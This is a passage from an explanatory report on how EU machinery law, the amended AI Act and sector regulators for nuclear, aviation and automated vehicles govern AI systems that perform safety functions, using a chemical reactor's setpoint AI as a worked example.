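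Annex III gives no failure probabilities, so a reviewer still needs the functional safety standards to decide whether 5 failures in 10,000 demands is acceptable. Manufacturers usually rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that create a presumption of compliance once the Commission has listed them. In April 2026, experts had almost finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new law, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission will attach restrictions to standards that don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A supplier that follows a listed standard may therefore still have to show separately that the AI complies.

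### When an outside assessor is compulsory

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own work and declares that the product complies. Part A of Annex I lists products that always need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Two entries concern AI, and both apply only to systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning and ensure a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessor examines the system but not the rest of the machine.

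*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, describes three routes for assessment by a notified body. The body can examine a sample product, after which the manufacturer checks that later units match it. It can instead assess the manufacturer's full quality system, or it can examine each unit individually. The last route would suit a one-off plant like the reactor.

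Conventional logic units that ensure safety functions are in Part B. Their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. A trip that uses conventional logic may therefore not need a notified body, but one that uses machine learning would.

The law defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025), written by a group of French standards experts, gives three examples that help apply this definition.

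| AI system | What it does | Safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that picks loose parts from a bin | Chooses how to grip each part, but can't change the robot's range, speed or acceleration | No |
| Camera on a construction vehicle | Warns the driver about a person in the vehicle's path, with no link to its safety controls | No |
| Camera on a table saw | Retracts the blade when a hand comes close | Yes, even though the saw has other protection |

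The reactor's setpoint AI resembles the robot because fixed logic limits what the AI can do. The thermal camera that can request a stop resembles the saw. TR 5469 puts the camera at usage level C as long as the owner doesn't rely on it to meet the risk target, but the Machinery Regulation could still require a notified body. So a reviewer can't infer the legal category from the usage level.

The distinction also creates a poor incentive, because the manufacturer might avoid the outside assessment if the camera only warned operators, but the feed would then stay open until somebody responded. UNM adds that a warning system can make a driver less attentive, so the manufacturer has to repeat the risk assessment even when the AI performs no safety function.

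Notified bodies have had few examples to follow. In 2025, UNM knew of no AI system that performed a safety function and had been validated by proven methods.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Some systems keep learning after installation, but engineers train most industrial models once and freeze them beforehand. People disagree about whether a frozen model that performs a safety function needs assessment by a notified body.

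The argument for leaving frozen models out of outside assessment rests on recital 55, in the Regulation's introductory text. The recital limits outside assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems, and excludes software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can't learn in service, and "self-evolving" would normally suggest something that is still changing.

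UNM takes the opposite view, reading the Regulation's AI provisions as referring to the part of an already trained model that turns inputs into outputs. Intertek (2025) also argues that behaviour acquired in training counts no matter when the training took place, because a frozen model can still respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but UNM's group had more varied interests, as it included manufacturers such as Michelin and Schneider Electric as well as test laboratories and the French labour ministry.

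Gorenflos López shows why recital 55 doesn't settle the matter. Many systems lie between software that can't learn and performs fixed functions and software that can learn and performs open-ended ones. The saw's camera can't learn in service, but nobody programmed its rule for recognising a hand, so it meets only one of the two conditions for the recital's exclusion.

The reasons for listing products in Part A support the broader reading. A product belongs there if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standard covers it or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain. Freezing a model does not supply a missing standard or settle how to assess the risk. However, these criteria govern what the Commission may add to the list, and a court could give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving".

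Official guidance hasn't resolved the dispute. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026. One covers cybersecurity and parts of the control-system rules, including the software log. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the Commission's guide won't be legally binding.

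Until this is settled, a manufacturer of a frozen safety component should plan for assessment by a notified body. The assessment may turn out to be an unnecessary expense, but skipping a compulsory one would mean selling an illegal product. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directive may need less work than they expect. According to the European Commission, those certificates stay valid until they expire, and a supplementary certificate can cover the new AI requirements alone.

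The same uncertainty affects the three rules for self-evolving machinery in section 1.2.1 of Annex III: the defined task, the one-year record and the ability to correct the system. The reactor's owner can avoid the argument by meeting all three, which adds little to what the earlier parts of the review already require.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in certain products that need outside assessment. A learned anti-collision device on a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

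*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The rules on training data would be the most important addition for a safety component on the reactor. Annex III currently has no specific requirement to check, for instance, whether the training data covered operation with warm cooling water.

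Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping rules. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of an AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but the result depends on what the delegated act contains.

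The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) present its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. They argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, and that technical standards can't create duties missing from the law. They also point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work.

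The unions are right about the last point, because the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 themselves list provisions that let companies combine AI checks with their existing risk and quality systems. This weakens the case for moving machinery, although one set of rules may still be easier to follow than two.

The complaint about limbo is less convincing as an objection to the move itself, because the same Regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in all such products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Forklifts wouldn't have had to comply any earlier if machinery had stayed under the AI Act. Workers lose a year of protection because of the postponement. They will lose more from the move only if the delegated act is late or weak. That risk is real, because no direct AI Act rules would fill the gap.

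The forklift will still be regulated in the meantime. From January 2027, its manufacturer must prevent control faults from creating hazards. If the learned brake counts as self-evolving, the forklift must also store data on its safety decisions for a year. That would supply the record missing from the unions' example, although the law makes it available to authorities, not to the driver. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until equivalent ones for machinery exist.

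Regulation 2026/1744 also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance or automation. The reactor's AI is meant to raise output and save cooling water, so it performs no safety function under this definition.

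But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the category just by describing the component's purpose as "optimisation" in the manual. For the reactor, the hazard study has to show whether a bad setpoint could endanger anyone despite the clamp, the trip and the relief device. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offers a general method for classifying AI in products, because an exhaustive list wasn't feasible. It dates from May 2026, before the new definition became law.

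### Duties and dates for critical infrastructure

The AI Act still applies directly to AI safety components in critical infrastructure. Gorenflos López quotes the list: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This would cover a model that closes a valve when the pressure in a public gas network gets too high, but not a model used on a reactor that makes a chemical for sale.

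| Supplier of the system | Company that uses it |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and check the quality of the training data | Follow the supplier's instructions |
| Write the technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people to oversee it |
| Show that it is accurate, robust and secure | Supply suitable and representative input data |
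| Run a quality system and correct faults | Monitor the system and report risks and incidents at once |
| Complete the conformity assessment | Tell workers before using it at their workplace |

The supplier of the gas-network model does its own conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, outside bodies currently assess only one of the listed high-risk uses, biometric systems such as face recognition.

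These duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. A supplier that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before that date can keep selling identical units without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A water company could therefore install a system in 2029 that has never met them. A reviewer should still ask for the compliance documents, and ask whether the supplier thinks retraining would be a significant change.

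| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery, and the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other listed products |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

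### Nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless vehicles

The Machinery Regulation largely leaves aircraft and road vehicles to their own laws. It also excludes machinery for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety. In all three fields, a public authority must give approval, whereas a machine's manufacturer can usually approve its own product.

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site writes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides whether safety-significant work may go ahead. In 2024, ONR and the US and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. Under them, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences if it fails and on how much autonomy it has. A model that sorts maintenance reports for a person to read would need little scrutiny, while one that adjusted a reactor's cooling by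 itself would need a great deal, even if it made few mistakes in tests. The US military similarly categorizes software by how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how much control the software has.

Regulation 2026/1744 keeps the existing approval system for civil aviation, so aviation authorities still decide what to approve. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. EASA left more autonomous systems for later. It wants evidence of how developers selected the data and trained the model, because tests of the finished model can't cover every situation that may arise in flight.

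EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated road vehicles. The manufacturer has to explain its safety concept, show that its simulations are credible and let the authority audit how the company manages safety. The authority also arranges tests on tracks and public roads. The Regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. By the formula in the section on tests, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total. The authority therefore can't rely on driving records alone, and manufacturers must keep reporting safety problems after approval.

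| System | What the applicant has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine without a learned safety function | A risk assessment and evidence that the machine meets Annex III | Usually the manufacturer |
| Machine with a self-evolving safety function | The same, with outside assessment of that system | A notified body, before the manufacturer declares compliance |
| AI at a British nuclear site | A safety case that reflects the AI's autonomy and the consequences of failure | ONR |
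| AI in an aircraft | Compliance with aviation rules, including evidence about data and training under EASA's proposal | An aviation authority |
| Fully automated road vehicle in the EU | A safety concept, a safety management system, credible simulations and test results | A national vehicle-approval authority |

The reactor's setpoint AI belongs in the first row. If the plant holds enough dangerous material, a regulator may examine it under other laws, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't require anyone outside the company to check this AI before start-up. The separate organisation the owner appoints for the design review may therefore be the only independent body to examine the AI.
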